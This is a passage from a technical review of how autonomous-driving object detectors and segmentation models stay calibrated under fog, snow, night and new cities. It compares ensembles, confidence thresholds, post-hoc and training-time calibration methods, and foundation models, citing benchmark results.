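The very high MCA probably has another cause. An ensemble's total variance is the average variance its members predict plus the spread of their predictions. The paper describes computing it only from the spread. If six detectors agree on a distant car's position to within ten centimetres but are all half a metre off, the spread greatly understates the error. For normally distributed errors, an MCA of 28.9% corresponds to standard deviations nearly three times too small. Adding the average variance the members predict might have corrected much of this.

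Other studies also show that the merging rule affects results. *GroupEnsemble* (2026) reports that averaging the confidences in each cluster made an image detector's detections underconfident, while taking the highest confidence made them slightly overconfident. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) uses four lidar detectors and keeps a box only if at least three of them find it, so the vote rejects some uncertain objects before any uncertainty threshold applies.

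The poor results are therefore better evidence about this way of merging boxes than about ensembles in general. The paper also reports no ensemble or dropout results under corruption or in Singapore, where disagreement between members should be most useful.

### What the simulated weather leaves out

MultiCorrupt simulates fog and snow but not rain. It models snowflakes as opaque spheres in the path of the laser and simulates reflections from wet ground. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *S2R-Bench*, point out that existing simulations leave out ice, water drops and snow on the sensors, as well as cars covered in snow. They recorded real snow and fog around Beijing and compared how detectors performed on these recordings and on simulations, including MultiCorrupt's. A camera detector trained in clear weather had an average precision for cars of 9.1 in real moderate snow and 7.9 in real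 fog. It scored 22.4 in MultiCorrupt's simulated snow and 22.7 in its simulated fog.

The real and simulated tests used different scenes, so weather may not explain the whole difference. The lidar comparison is less useful because the simulated snow may never have been applied to the lidar data. The lidar detector scored exactly 33.2 under both light and moderate simulated snow, the same as under MultiCorrupt's brightness setting, which changes only camera images.

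Rain also changes how strongly surfaces reflect a laser. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports weaker returns from wet metal poles and traffic signs. But spray from other vehicles may affect confidence more, because it can look like an object. In *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021), lidar detectors reported nonexistent objects inside the spray. The camera detector drew boxes of the wrong size, mistook nearby rear lights for distant cars and missed some vehicles, mostly at night.

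*Towards Robust 3D Object Detection In Rainy Conditions* (2023) found the same ghost objects with SECOND trained on good-weather data, and *SemanticSpray++* (2024) found them with lidar detectors trained on nuScenes. High-confidence ghosts would be a kind of error that scattered snowflakes may not cause, but the reported results do not compare the detectors' confidence with their precision in spray.

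nuScenes does contain real rain, and *BEVUDA++* used it to test accuracy. BEVDepth, trained on sunny scenes, had an mAP of 0.196 in real rain and 0.079 in simulated fog. Measuring D-ECE on the same split would show whether a correction fitted in dry weather holds in real rain.

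## 2D camera detectors at a fixed confidence threshold in fog and in other cities

The tests of 3D detectors under simulated bad weather averaged calibration error over twelve confidence thresholds, but a vehicle in use has only one, or one for each object class. Engineers usually choose this threshold on source data and keep it wherever the vehicle drives. If fog or a new city changes the confidence scores, the detector can miss more road users or report more false detections at the same threshold. In the main test on driving images from other places, missed objects far outnumbered false detections, and calibration scores do not count missed objects.

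### Why a detector needs a threshold

A detector outputs far more boxes than there are objects. ATSS, an image detector that Oksuz and colleagues tested, produced 86 boxes per photograph on COCO, where a photograph contains seven objects on average. Most of these boxes have low scores, so a vehicle needs a confidence threshold to select which ones to act on. Average precision does not help choose that threshold, because adding boxes with lower scores than the existing ones never reduces it.

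Oksuz and colleagues therefore used the localisation-recall-precision error (LRP), which penalises false boxes, missed objects and badly placed boxes. With $N_{TP}$ right boxes, $N_{FP}$ false boxes and $N_{FN}$ missed objects,

$$\text{LRP} = \frac{1}{N_{TP}+N_{FP}+N_{FN}}\left(N_{FP}+N_{FN}+\sum_{\text{right boxes}}\frac{1-\text{IoU}}{1-\tau}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is the IoU a box needs to count as right. Lower is better. For each class, they chose the threshold with the lowest LRP on source images. On COCO, the best threshold was around 0.3 for ATSS and 0.7 for Faster R-CNN, an older detector, and both then output about six boxes per image. A shared threshold of 0.5 would have left ATSS with only two.

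Calibration scores also depend on the threshold. When Oksuz and colleagues added useless zero-confidence boxes to Faster R-CNN's output until each image had 500 boxes, the detector's LaECE fell from 15.1% to 0.9%.

Suppose a detector with a confidence threshold of 0.5 encounters 1,000 pedestrians in its home city. It correctly detects 900 of them and produces 100 false boxes, all with a confidence of 0.9. In fog, half of the correct boxes and half of the false ones drop to 0.4, so the threshold removes them. In a new city, the correct boxes keep their scores, but 500 more false boxes appear at 0.9 and pass the threshold.

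| | Home city | Fog | New city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right boxes kept | 900 | 450 | 900 |
| False boxes kept | 100 | 50 | 600 |
| Pedestrians missed | 100 | 550 | 100 |
| Precision | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| D-ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| LRP, if right boxes fit perfectly | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.44 |

The detector misses more than half of the pedestrians in fog, yet its D-ECE is still 0. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would recover the missed pedestrians but also add 50 false boxes. In the new city, no threshold helps because the false boxes score as high as the correct ones.

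### A detector that can reject an image

In 2023, Oksuz and colleagues proposed self-aware object detection, in which a detector must reject images unlike its training data, give calibrated confidences on the images it accepts, and keep working under distribution shift. They built two such detectors for driving, from Faster R-CNN and ATSS, and trained them on nuImages, a set of camera images from the makers of nuScenes.

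The main test set, BDD45K, contains 45,000 images from BDD100K, many of them taken at night or in bad weather. It has three classes: pedestrians, vehicles and bicycles. BDD100K labels cyclists and their bicycles separately, while nuImages puts both in one box, so the researchers merged the BDD100K boxes to match. They also made copies of the images with noise, blur, simulated weather and other corruptions.

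The detector calculates an image's uncertainty by averaging one minus the confidence of each of its three most confident boxes. Boxes at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give an uncertainty of 0.2. If the uncertainty exceeds a limit, the detector rejects the image and returns no boxes. Setting the limit would normally require unfamiliar images, but the researchers made substitutes by blacking out every labelled object in the nuImages validation images. They then chose the limit that best separated the altered images from the originals.

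Faster R-CNN accepted 94% of the BDD45K images and rejected 88% of 110,000 images without road users, such as photographs of animals and house numbers. ATSS accepted 96% and rejected 78%. The rule works well for irrelevant images, but it would accept a foggy scene with three clearly visible cars even if the detector had missed every pedestrian. It might also reject an empty road, since nothing there would score highly. This was not tested, because every BDD45K image contained at least one road user.

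Oksuz and colleagues fitted a calibration correction for each class on nuImages and applied it to BDD45K. The table gives LaECE in percent, and a box counts as correct if its IoU is above 0.1.

| Correction | Faster R-CNN | ATSS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 16.8 |
| Linear regression | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| Isotonic regression | 10.2 | 9.7 |

Before correction, Faster R-CNN was overconfident on BDD45K while ATSS was underconfident, so the same change of dataset does not miscalibrate every detector in the same direction. Much of Faster R-CNN's calibration error was present before the shift. Its uncorrected LaECE was 23.5% on nuImages, only three points lower than on BDD45K, although its average precision fell from 55.0 on nuImages to 23.2 on BDD45K.

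### Nine misses for every false box

Oksuz and colleagues also reported the share of boxes that were false and the share of objects the detectors missed. The table converts these shares into counts per 1,000 real objects. The counts are approximate because the published shares appear to be averages over classes. The last two rows are for detectors trained on COCO and tested on 45,000 everyday photographs from Objects365.

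| Detector and test images | Found | Missed | False boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, BDD45K | 419 | 581 | 64 |
| ATSS, BDD45K | 443 | 557 | 73 |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD45K with corruptions | 253 | 747 | 35 |
| ATSS, BDD45K with corruptions | 275 | 725 | 46 |
| Faster R-CNN, Objects365 | 477 | 523 | 449 |
| ATSS, Objects365 | 472 | 528 | 432 |

On BDD45K, Faster R-CNN missed nine objects for every false box, so misses would far outnumber confident false detections even if every false box had high confidence. A threshold with the lowest LRP normally keeps the two error rates roughly equal, as it did on Objects365. The imbalance on BDD45K therefore suggests that the nuImages thresholds were too high there. The best thresholds computed for BDD45K rarely matched those from nuImages, and they differed most for bicycles.

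Some of the misses may have other causes. BDD45K has about twelve labelled objects per image and the nuImages validation set about six, so BDD45K probably contains denser traffic or more small, distant objects. Rejected images also count as misses, but there were few.

Corrupting the images made the detectors look better calibrated. Faster R-CNN's calibration error (LaECE) fell from 9.5% to 7.2%, while its share of missed objects rose from 58% to 75%. The true share of missed objects was probably higher than 75%, because the test did not penalise the detector for rejecting the most severely corrupted images.

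Faster R-CNN was overconfident mostly about where it placed its boxes. Its precision on BDD45K was 0.87 and the average IoU of its correct boxes was 0.74, which gives a LaECE target of about 0.64. Its uncorrected LaECE was 0.265, so its average confidence was at most about 0.91. That is only 0.04 above its precision, so on average it was barely overconfident about whether an object was there. A stricter IoU threshold would count more of the badly placed boxes as confident errors.

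### Flaws in comparing calibration methods

Training-time calibration, an alternative to post-hoc calibration, adds a term to the training loss that penalises badly calibrated confidences. By 2023, several papers had reported that training-time methods worked better than post-hoc ones, including under shift. In 2024, Kuzucu and colleagues found that the usual way of comparing the two favoured training-time methods in several ways.

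The earlier papers measured D-ECE on boxes scoring above 0.3 but average precision on the top 100 boxes in each image, so the two scores were computed on different sets of boxes. The ranking of methods also depended on the choice of 0.3. At that threshold, Cal-DETR, a training-time method, had the lowest D-ECE of the methods compared, but temperature scaling did much better at every other threshold.

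The post-hoc methods were also at a disadvantage because researchers had fitted temperature scaling on BDD100K for detectors trained on Cityscapes. Choosing the thresholds on BDD100K as well raised the LRP error on Cityscapes from 57.2 to 60.3. The detector and test images were the same in both cases, so this is direct evidence that a threshold chosen on one driving dataset can be wrong for another.

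Poor training also affected the results. Earlier papers trained Deformable DETR, a transformer detector, for only 50 passes through the roughly 3,000 training images in Cityscapes. With this schedule, Cal-DETR reduced D-ECE from 13.8% to 8.4%. When Kuzucu and colleagues trained both versions four times longer on larger images, D-ECE was 2.9% for the ordinary detector and 4.0% for Cal-DETR.

*Beyond Classification* (Popordanoska, Tiulpin and Blaschko, 2024) instead averages D-ECE over several IoU thresholds. Suppose a box has an IoU of 0.6 and a confidence of $p$. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the box counts as correct and its error is $1-p$. At 0.75, it counts as wrong and its error is $p$. The average of the two errors is 0.5 for any $p$, so a better confidence cannot improve the score.

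Kuzucu and colleagues proposed a different target, in which confidence should equal the expected IoU of the box, with 0 for a box that touches no object. Their error measure, LaECE₀, is LaECE with the average IoU of all the boxes in a bin as the target. They report it together with LRP on the same boxes, so that a detector cannot score well by hiding difficult objects. To calibrate a detector, they use labelled source images that it was not trained on:

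1. For each class, find the threshold with the lowest LRP and discard the boxes below it.
2. Fit Platt scaling or isotonic regression to the remaining boxes, with their IoUs as targets.
3. Choose a second threshold for the corrected confidences, again by LRP.
4. Keep both thresholds and the correction for all later tests, including those under shift.

### Results in simulated fog

Kuzucu and colleagues trained Deformable DETR on Cityscapes and tested it on 250 clear images and on foggy versions of the same images, with visibilities of 600, 300 and 150 metres. TCD, BPC and Cal-DETR are training-time methods. All figures are in percent.

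| Method | LaECE₀, clear | LaECE₀, fog | LRP, clear | LRP, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 20.3 | 18.5 | 57.2 | 69.4 |
| TCD | 16.8 | 24.4 | 59.2 | 71.6 |
| BPC | 23.8 | 24.7 | 64.9 | 73.8 |
| Cal-DETR | 21.3 | 20.0 | 56.9 | 71.0 |
| Platt scaling | 9.6 | 11.3 | 57.2 | 69.4 |
| Isotonic regression | 9.0 | 10.0 | 56.8 | 69.5 |

Fog made the uncalibrated detector clearly less accurate, but its calibration error fell slightly. Isotonic regression fitted on clear images worked nearly as well in fog, although it could not restore the lost accuracy. LRP combines missed objects, false boxes and poorly placed boxes, so these totals do not show which of them caused the drop in accuracy.

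The correction transferred less well to other shifts. On images with noise, blur and similar corruptions, isotonic regression reduced LaECE₀ from 21.4% to 16.4%. On the Objects365 photographs, it raised the calibration error of a COCO-trained detector from 16.4% to 17.2%. Foggy Cityscapes is an easy test for a correction fitted on the source data because it differs from that data only in its fog.

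Claims that the training-time methods improve calibration across domains look weak beside these results. *Bridging Precision and Confidence* (2023), the paper that introduced BPC, reported lower calibration error than strong baselines in and out of domain, using datasets that included Cityscapes, BDD100K and Sim10k, a set of video-game images. In the fog test, BPC had a higher error than no calibration. Kuzucu and colleagues did not repeat the original tests on Sim10k or BDD100K, so BPC may still help there, but the original evidence depended on a type of comparison they showed to be unreliable.

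The advantage of post-hoc calibration also depends on the measure. On COCO, Platt scaling fitted for precision reduced D-ECE from 12.8% to 0.9%, compared with 8.7% for Cal-DETR. On clear Cityscapes images, the uncalibrated detector already had a D-ECE of 3.2%, and isotonic regression reduced it to 1.5%. Fitting isotonic regression for box overlap instead raised D-ECE to 14.2%. A single confidence score cannot give both the probability that an object is there and the expected fit of its box, so engineers have to choose the one the rest of the software needs.

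*Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), on detecting people in infrared drone images, accepts the 2024 result but argues that a training loss can still be useful if it targets something post-hoc calibration cannot repair. Its example is the rule for counting a predicted box as correct, because IoU works badly for objects only a few pixels wide.

### A separate threshold for each kind of weather

If a source threshold discards too many objects in fog, engineers could choose a different one for fog. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) measured how many false boxes this adds. The study used YOLOv8x, a detector trained on COCO, without retraining it. The test images came from BDD100K and from DAWN, a set of about 1,000 real traffic photographs in fog, rain, snow and sand.

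They allowed the detector to miss an average of 20% of the objects in an image. For each kind of weather, they used half the images to find the highest threshold $t$ that satisfied

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(t)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le 0.2,$$

where $n$ is the number of images and $\hat{R}(t)$ the average share of objects missed in them. The extra terms allow for the small sample. With 128 images, the measured share must be at most 19.4%. The method is called conformal risk control, and its guarantee holds only if later images come from the same conditions.

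With one threshold for all of DAWN, the detector missed 25.1% of the objects in fog. Separate thresholds for each kind of weather kept the share of missed objects below the 20% limit, with 1.6 to 6.2 false boxes per image. With a threshold chosen on clear days in BDD100K, 28% to 36% of objects were missed at night, and meeting the 20% limit there meant accepting 43 to 117 false boxes per image. Between 11% and 18% of objects had no matching box even at a confidence of 0.001, so no usable threshold could recover them.

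Taylor and colleagues also let the user decide how many false boxes, $\lambda$, are worth accepting to avoid one miss. If a box has probability $p$ of being real, keeping it costs $1-p$ false boxes on average and dropping it costs $\lambda p$. The best rule is therefore to keep the box if

$$p \ge \frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

For $\lambda=10$, this means keeping every box with a probability of at least 9.1%. They estimated $p$ with a small model that uses the detector's scores and other outputs, fitted on about 22,000 BDD100K images. It was well calibrated on other BDD100K images, with an ECE of 0.11%, though most of the boxes it scored were probably easy background. In DAWN's fog, 17% of the boxes near the 9.1% cut-off were real, so the model was underconfident about them and the rule would drop some that were worth keeping.

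Separate thresholds for each kind of weather did no better than a single threshold by this measure. Separate thresholds help keep misses under a fixed limit, but they do not make the detector better at telling real objects from false detections. Taylor and colleagues plan to combine the user's choice of $\lambda$ with a guaranteed limit on misses.

### Pedestrians without a usable score

Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, ran a smaller YOLOv8 detector on PIE and JAAD, two collections of video from moving vehicles. The study tested explanations of the detections, not their calibration. It produced a heat map of the image regions that seemed to matter for each detection, then removed those regions to see how quickly the detector's response fell. At similar detection strengths, the heat maps were less faithful to the detector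 on PIE than on JAAD, so an explanation method that works on one dataset may work less well on another.

The study's selection of pedestrians also indicates how many the detector missed. Florez-Zela sampled 6,000 labelled pedestrians from each dataset and kept those with a matching box that had a confidence of at least 0.001. This excluded 27% of the sample from PIE and 21% from JAAD. The lowest-scoring third of the remaining pedestrians had confidences below 0.284 in PIE and 0.164 in JAAD.

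At YOLOv8's default threshold of 0.25, the detector would miss at least 47% of the sampled pedestrians in JAAD and between 27% and 51% in PIE. Many of those missed were probably very small. The sample included pedestrians only 30 pixels tall, and shrinking the images for the detector reduced them to about ten pixels. The study did not count false boxes, so it cannot show whether the low scores were underconfident.

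Misses may not outnumber false detections for every detector or threshold. When Finkbeiner and colleagues moved lidar detectors to a bicycle, the detectors often reported poles and plants as pedestrians, and lowering a camera detector's threshold at night can produce dozens of false boxes per image. Measuring confident false detections directly would require counting the false boxes above a high score, such as 0.9, before and after the shift. None of these camera studies reports that count for fog or a new city.

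## Segmentation models trained on European streets and tested in India, fog and darkness

A detector's calibration error leaves out the road users it misses, but a segmentation model's includes them, because the model gives every pixel a label and a confidence, even when it mislabels a pedestrian as road or building. For ordinary models trained on Cityscapes, calibration error was below 2% on other Cityscapes images and between 8% and 21% on real images of bad weather and darkness.

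### The baseline study

De Jorge and colleagues published the baseline study in 2023, and its models are now dated. They tested Cityscapes-trained models on other Cityscapes images, on Indian roads (IDD), and in fog, rain and snow, and at night (ACDC). The older models used ResNet, a convolutional network, which builds its description of an image from small neighbouring patches. Three newer families, SETR, Segmenter and SegFormer, used transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. ConvNeXt, also newer, is a convolutional network with some design changes inspired by transformers.

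The study measured four things:

- Accuracy, as mean intersection over union (mIoU), the IoU of each class's predicted and true pixels, averaged over the classes.
- Calibration, as ECE over pixels.
- Ranking of errors, or whether wrong pixels had lower confidence than right ones.
- Detection of unfamiliar images, or whether a model's average confidence over an image was lower for IDD and ACDC than for Cityscapes.

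The table gives some of the results in percent. The two SegFormer rows differ only in how long the model trained.

| Model | mIoU: Cityscapes | mIoU: IDD | mIoU: ACDC | ECE: Cityscapes | ECE: IDD | ECE: ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.4 | 57.5 | 47.5 | 0.67 | 5.18 | 19.47 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 80.4 | 64.1 | 58.8 | 0.77 | 5.53 | 18.95 |
| Segmenter | 76.2 | 62.0 | 63.2 | 0.83 | 4.14 | 18.59 |
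| SegFormer-B5 | 80.9 | 62.5 | 59.4 | 1.93 | 6.46 | 21.37 |
| SegFormer-B5, half the training | 80.2 | 63.0 | 57.0 | 1.07 | 5.32 | 21.27 |

On ACDC, Segmenter's mIoU was 16 points higher than ResNet-50's, but its calibration error was less than one point lower. Segmenter was about as accurate on ACDC as on IDD, yet its calibration error was more than four times as high on ACDC.

Part of the explanation may be that mIoU weights every class equally, while ECE weights every pixel equally. Mislabelling a large dark sky affects one class out of 19 but a large share of the pixels. A greater worry for driving is that a model could confidently mislabel every cyclist and its ECE would barely change, because cyclists fill so few pixels.

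### Where the fortyfold rise comes from

De Jorge and colleagues found that segmentation error (100 minus mIoU) was about twice as high on ACDC as on Cityscapes for the newer models and about three times as high for the older ones, while calibration error was about forty times as high for all of them.

The last figure is so large mainly because expected calibration error (ECE) on Cityscapes was tiny. The researchers also divided every model's ECE by the lowest ECE that any model had on Cityscapes, not by the model's own. If the lowest ECE was 0.5%, an ECE of 20% on ACDC counts as a fortyfold rise. Relative to each model's own ECE on Cityscapes, the increases in the table range from 11-fold to 29-fold. The two versions of SegFormer-B5 had almost the same ECE on ACDC, but the increase was 11-fold for one and 20-fold for the other because their ECEs on Cityscapes differed.

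In absolute terms, ECE rose by 18 to 20 percentage points on ACDC and by three to five on IDD, so bad weather and darkness harmed calibration much more than Indian streets did. However, the IDD figure excludes errors on classes that Cityscapes lacks, such as auto-rickshaws, which a model trained on Cityscapes can only mislabel.

### One temperature, sixteen temperatures, or one per pixel

De Jorge and colleagues tried three corrections that needed no images from India or ACDC. They fitted each on Cityscapes images from cities they kept out of the test.

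Ordinary temperature scaling worked best on Cityscapes but brought little improvement on IDD or ACDC.

The second method, clustered temperature scaling, sorts the calibration images into 16 groups by the features the network extracts. Each group gets its own temperature, and a new image gets the temperature of the nearest group. This also helped little when the calibration images came only from Cityscapes, because none of the groups resembled a night or snow scene. Altering the colours and brightness of the Cityscapes images to make the groups more varied did not reliably help. When the calibration images included IDD and ACDC, clustering clearly reduced the calibration error on both datasets.

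Even with suitable images, fitting separate temperatures to more groups does not guarantee a lower ECE. For example, a model's confidence might be 0.1 too low in one group of images and 0.1 too high in another of the same size. If the outputs fall in the same confidence bins, the errors cancel and the overall ECE is 0. Separate temperatures might then leave confidence 0.05 too high in both groups, which improves calibration in each group but raises the overall ECE to 0.05.

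The third method, local temperature scaling, trains a small network to predict a temperature for every pixel from the image and the segmentation model's logits. For pixel $v$ with logits $z_v$ and predicted temperature $\tau_v$, the corrected probabilities are

$$q_v = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{z_v}{\tau_v}\right).$$

As with a single temperature, the predicted classes stay the same.

Local temperature scaling was clearly the best of the three methods outside Cityscapes, especially on ACDC. For some models, it did better there than a single temperature fitted on ACDC itself. It also ranked errors better on ACDC, because giving pixels different temperatures can move doubtful ones down the confidence ranking. Its small network gave unfamiliar images higher temperatures, which lower confidence. Since this reduced the calibration error, the models must have been mostly overconfident.

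The small network usually did better on ACDC with only the image as input than with only the logits, while on Cityscapes the logits alone worked best. The network may have learned what unreliable parts of an image look like from dark or blurred patches in Cityscapes. Training it on all three datasets further reduced the error on IDD and ACDC but increased the error on Cityscapes.

*Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues, 2026) identifies a flaw in this method. Adding the same number to all of a pixel's logits leaves its probabilities unchanged but changes the input to the small network. For example, logits of 2 and 0 give a probability of 0.88, and so do logits of 12 and 10. If the network predicts a temperature of 1 for the first pair and 2 for the second, the corrected probabilities are 0.88 and 0.73.

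Giving the network the logarithms of the probabilities instead of the raw logits removes the problem. Kirscher and colleagues made a similar change to several calibration methods, and it usually improved calibration, including on artificially corrupted images. However, the change may discard useful information, since some methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs rely on the overall level of the logits.

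### Why accurate models missed unfamiliar images

In the 2023 study, the models with the highest accuracy on Cityscapes were generally the worst at distinguishing IDD and ACDC images from Cityscapes images, and a small ResNet-18 was the best. The researchers measured this with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here is the chance that a random Cityscapes image gets a higher average confidence than a random image from IDD or ACDC. Scores ranged from roughly 0.4 to 1.0. Guessing would score 0.5, so some models did no better than guessing.

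The measure itself accounts for some of this. Suppose two perfectly calibrated models are both right on 95% of Cityscapes pixels, but on ACDC one is right on 60% and the other on 85%. The first model's average confidence falls by 35 points, which makes ACDC images easy to spot. The second model's falls by only 10 points, so ACDC images are harder to spot, even though it is the better model for driving.

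Overconfidence probably also contributed. The newer models had calibration errors of about 20% on ACDC because their confidence had not fallen as far as their accuracy. Clustered and local temperature scaling both improved the detection of unfamiliar images, because those images tended to receive higher temperatures, although clustered scaling hardly improved calibration.

### Foundation models

*The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that tested foundation models, which learn general features from a very large and varied dataset before engineers train them for a particular task. In one track, entrants could train only on Cityscapes. Some test images came from ACDC, and others were real photographs of unusual objects on roads. The rest were Cityscapes images with altered backgrounds or with added raindrops, lens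 flare or strange objects.

Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman (2024) won that track with DINOv2, a foundation model for images, as described in *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge*. They added one linear layer to turn its features into classes and trained the whole network on Cityscapes. The table compares some of their versions with SegFormer-B5. The first three scores are averages over ACDC and the four altered versions of Cityscapes. Error ranking is an AUROC for separating correctly classified pixels from misclassified ones, and the last column is a combined score for how well a model assigns low confidence to unfamiliar objects.

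| Model | mIoU | ECE | Error ranking | Unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 small, linear layer | 66.5 | 2.5 | 91.8 | 70.6 |
| DINOv2 large, linear layer | 75.9 | 1.7 | 92.3 | 84.8 |
| DINOv2 giant, linear layer | 77.6 | 1.8 | 92.3 | 83.4 |
| DINOv2 giant, Mask2Former decoder | 78.2 | 5.0 | 87.9 | 92.1 |
| SegFormer-B5 | 67.4 | 30.7 | 77.2 | 49.2 |

The trade-off from 2023 did not reappear in this contest. The large DINOv2 model was both more accurate than the small one and better at spotting unfamiliar objects. Across all entries, Vu and colleagues found no correlation between the combined scores for segmentation and those for unfamiliar objects. However, spotting a strange object on the road is a different task from handling a whole image taken in snow.

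DINOv2 was also far better calibrated. If the five sets count equally in the average, the large model's ECE on ACDC was at most 8.5%, less than half of what de Jorge and colleagues measured for older models. But the gap between DINOv2 and SegFormer-B5 in this table is probably too large. SegFormer-B5 had an ECE of 21.4% on ACDC in the 2023 study, and most of the sets here are altered Cityscapes images, which should be easier than ACDC. The organisers may have computed SegFormer-B5's confidences differently.

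Pretraining on a huge collection does not explain the low ECE either. Kerssies and colleagues also tested a network pretrained on ImageNet, a much smaller collection of photographs, and its ECE was 1.7% even though its mIoU was only 44.9. Replacing DINOv2's linear layer with the Mask2Former decoder raised ECE from 1.8% to 5.0%. This decoder predicts a set of regions and a class for each, then combines them into a score for every pixel. How a model produces its confidences may therefore matter as much as its pretraining, but Kerssies and colleagues do not explain the low ECE.

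### Uncertainty methods in simulated rain and fog

Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026), in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, tested whether uncertainty methods improve a foundation model's confidences. They combined the image encoder of SAM2, a segmentation foundation model, with a new decoder, and trained the result on Cityscapes. They then compared four methods on clear images and on versions with the heaviest available simulated rain or fog:

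- Test-time augmentation averages the model's outputs over flipped and resized copies of the image.
- Monte Carlo dropout, here with ten passes.
- A deep sub-ensemble averages ten decoders that share one encoder, which costs less than ten full models.
- Evidential learning trains the network to output an amount of evidence for each class, with little evidence for any class meaning high uncertainty.

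The table gives each method's ECE (%), the share of wrong pixels it flagged as uncertain (%), and its time per image (ms).

| Method | ECE: clear | ECE: rain | ECE: fog | Flagged: clear | Flagged: rain | Flagged: fog | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 5.09 | 3.09 | 76.2 | 80.9 | 80.1 | 59 |
| Test-time augmentation | 1.76 | 0.84 | 7.46 | 81.3 | 83.9 | 77.4 | 203 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.30 | 5.33 | 5.67 | 80.2 | 78.3 | 81.4 | 656 |
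| Deep sub-ensemble | 0.65 | 7.07 | 4.82 | 91.7 | 83.2 | 89.5 | 315 |
| Evidential learning | 4.97 | 12.24 | 14.26 | 51.1 | 75.1 | 67.1 | 73 |

No method was best in every condition. The sub-ensemble had the lowest ECE on clear images, but its ECE was higher than the plain model's in rain and fog. Its decoders all receive the same features from the encoder, so they may agree on a wrong prediction when those features are wrong. Test-time augmentation had the lowest ECE in rain, but in fog its ECE was more than twice the plain model's. Some of these increases in ECE could come from underconfidence, because averaging predictions tends to lower confidence and one of the image copies used in test-time augmentation was upside down.

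The flagging scores are inflated because every method flagged about half of each image. A pixel counted as uncertain if its uncertainty was above the median for its image. Random flagging would catch 50% of the errors, almost exactly what evidential learning achieved on clear images. The sub-ensemble caught 89.5% of the errors in fog, a real improvement on the plain model's 80.1%, but a vehicle could not treat half of every image as unreliable.

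The plain model's mIoU fell from 76.6 on clear images to 46.7 in simulated rain, about as low as ResNet-50's on ACDC. Its ECE rose only to 5.1%, compared with 19.5% for ResNet-50. Both the models and the images differ, so this comparison does not show that foundation models stay calibrated in real rain.

### Semantic Prism on ACDC

*Semantic Prism* (Cai, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on Cityscapes and tested it on 406 ACDC images of real bad weather, without the domain adaptation that *DA-Cal* (2026) adds. The model adapts an image generator to repaint each street scene with a fixed colour for every class. It calculates class probabilities from the distance between each painted pixel's colour and the class colours, and a small second network corrects them. The table gives mIoU and ECE in percent, and an AUROC for ranking errors by confidence.

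| Model | mIoU | ECE | Error ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ with ResNet-101 | 39.7 | 10.2 | 0.861 |
| SegFormer-B0 | 46.5 | 10.6 | 0.841 |
| Mask2Former | 49.7 | 9.7 | 0.897 |
| DDP (diffusion model) | 51.2 | 12.6 | 0.711 |
| Semantic Prism | 46.9 | 8.5 | 0.890 |

Semantic Prism had the lowest ECE, but only by about two percentage points over SegFormer-B0. DDP was the most accurate model but had the worst calibration and error ranking, so the 2023 finding that better accuracy does not bring better calibration still holds among these models. These ECEs are about half those reported by de Jorge and colleagues, but ECEs can be safely compared only within each study, because the two studies used different model versions and Cai and colleagues tested at a reduced resolution.

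Ratios are misleading here too. Semantic Prism's ECE rose 21-fold from Cityscapes to ACDC and SegFormer-B0's rose tenfold, but Semantic Prism was better calibrated on both datasets. Its ratio is larger because its ECE on Cityscapes was lower, at 0.41% compared with 1.08% for SegFormer-B0.

Cai and colleagues also built a separate score for finding wrong pixels. It adds together the pixel's own uncertainty, the average uncertainty of the surrounding 5 × 5 pixels, and how much the second network changed the first set of probabilities. On ACDC, this raised the AUROC from 0.890 to 0.908 and average precision from 0.658 to 0.756. Adding only the neighbouring pixels gave an average precision of 0.666, and adding only the second network's changes gave 0.655, so nearly all of the gain required both. The paper does not explain why. The full model processes only 1.6 images per second on a data-centre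 chip, which is too slow for a moving vehicle.

Semantic Prism made the most errors at night, when it mislabelled 35% of pixels, compared with 22% in snow, 12% in fog and 9% in rain. The separate error score was also least accurate at telling mislabelled pixels from correct ones at night, with an AUROC of 0.852. The breakdown by condition does not include ECE, so it does not show whether the model was also most overconfident at night.

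### Giving credit for abstaining at night

Parts of a night image may be so dark that nobody can tell what they show. Ordinary tests either leave these pixels out or count any wrong label as an error, so a model gains nothing by being unsure about them. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2020), in *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation*, designed a test that rewards a model for abstaining there. They drove the same routes in Zurich by day and by night, and annotators labelled 201 night images in two steps:

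1. Looking only at the night image, mark the regions that cannot be recognised. These are the invalid regions.
2. Using a daytime image of the same place, label as much of the night image as possible, including the invalid regions.

Of the 367 million labelled pixels, 90 million were invalid, about a quarter. Without the daytime images, the annotators could not have labelled them.

The model abstains on every pixel whose confidence is below a threshold. For each class, the score is the uncertainty-aware intersection over union,

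$$\text{UIoU} = \frac{TP + TI}{TP + TI + FP + FN + FI}.$$

$TP$ is the number of pixels the model correctly assigned to the class, $FP$ the number it wrongly assigned to the class, and $FN$ the number of pixels of the class it assigned to another. $TI$ is the number of pixels of the class where the model abstained and the annotators could not identify the class either. $FI$ is the number where the model abstained but the annotators could identify the class. If the model never abstains, UIoU equals ordinary IoU.

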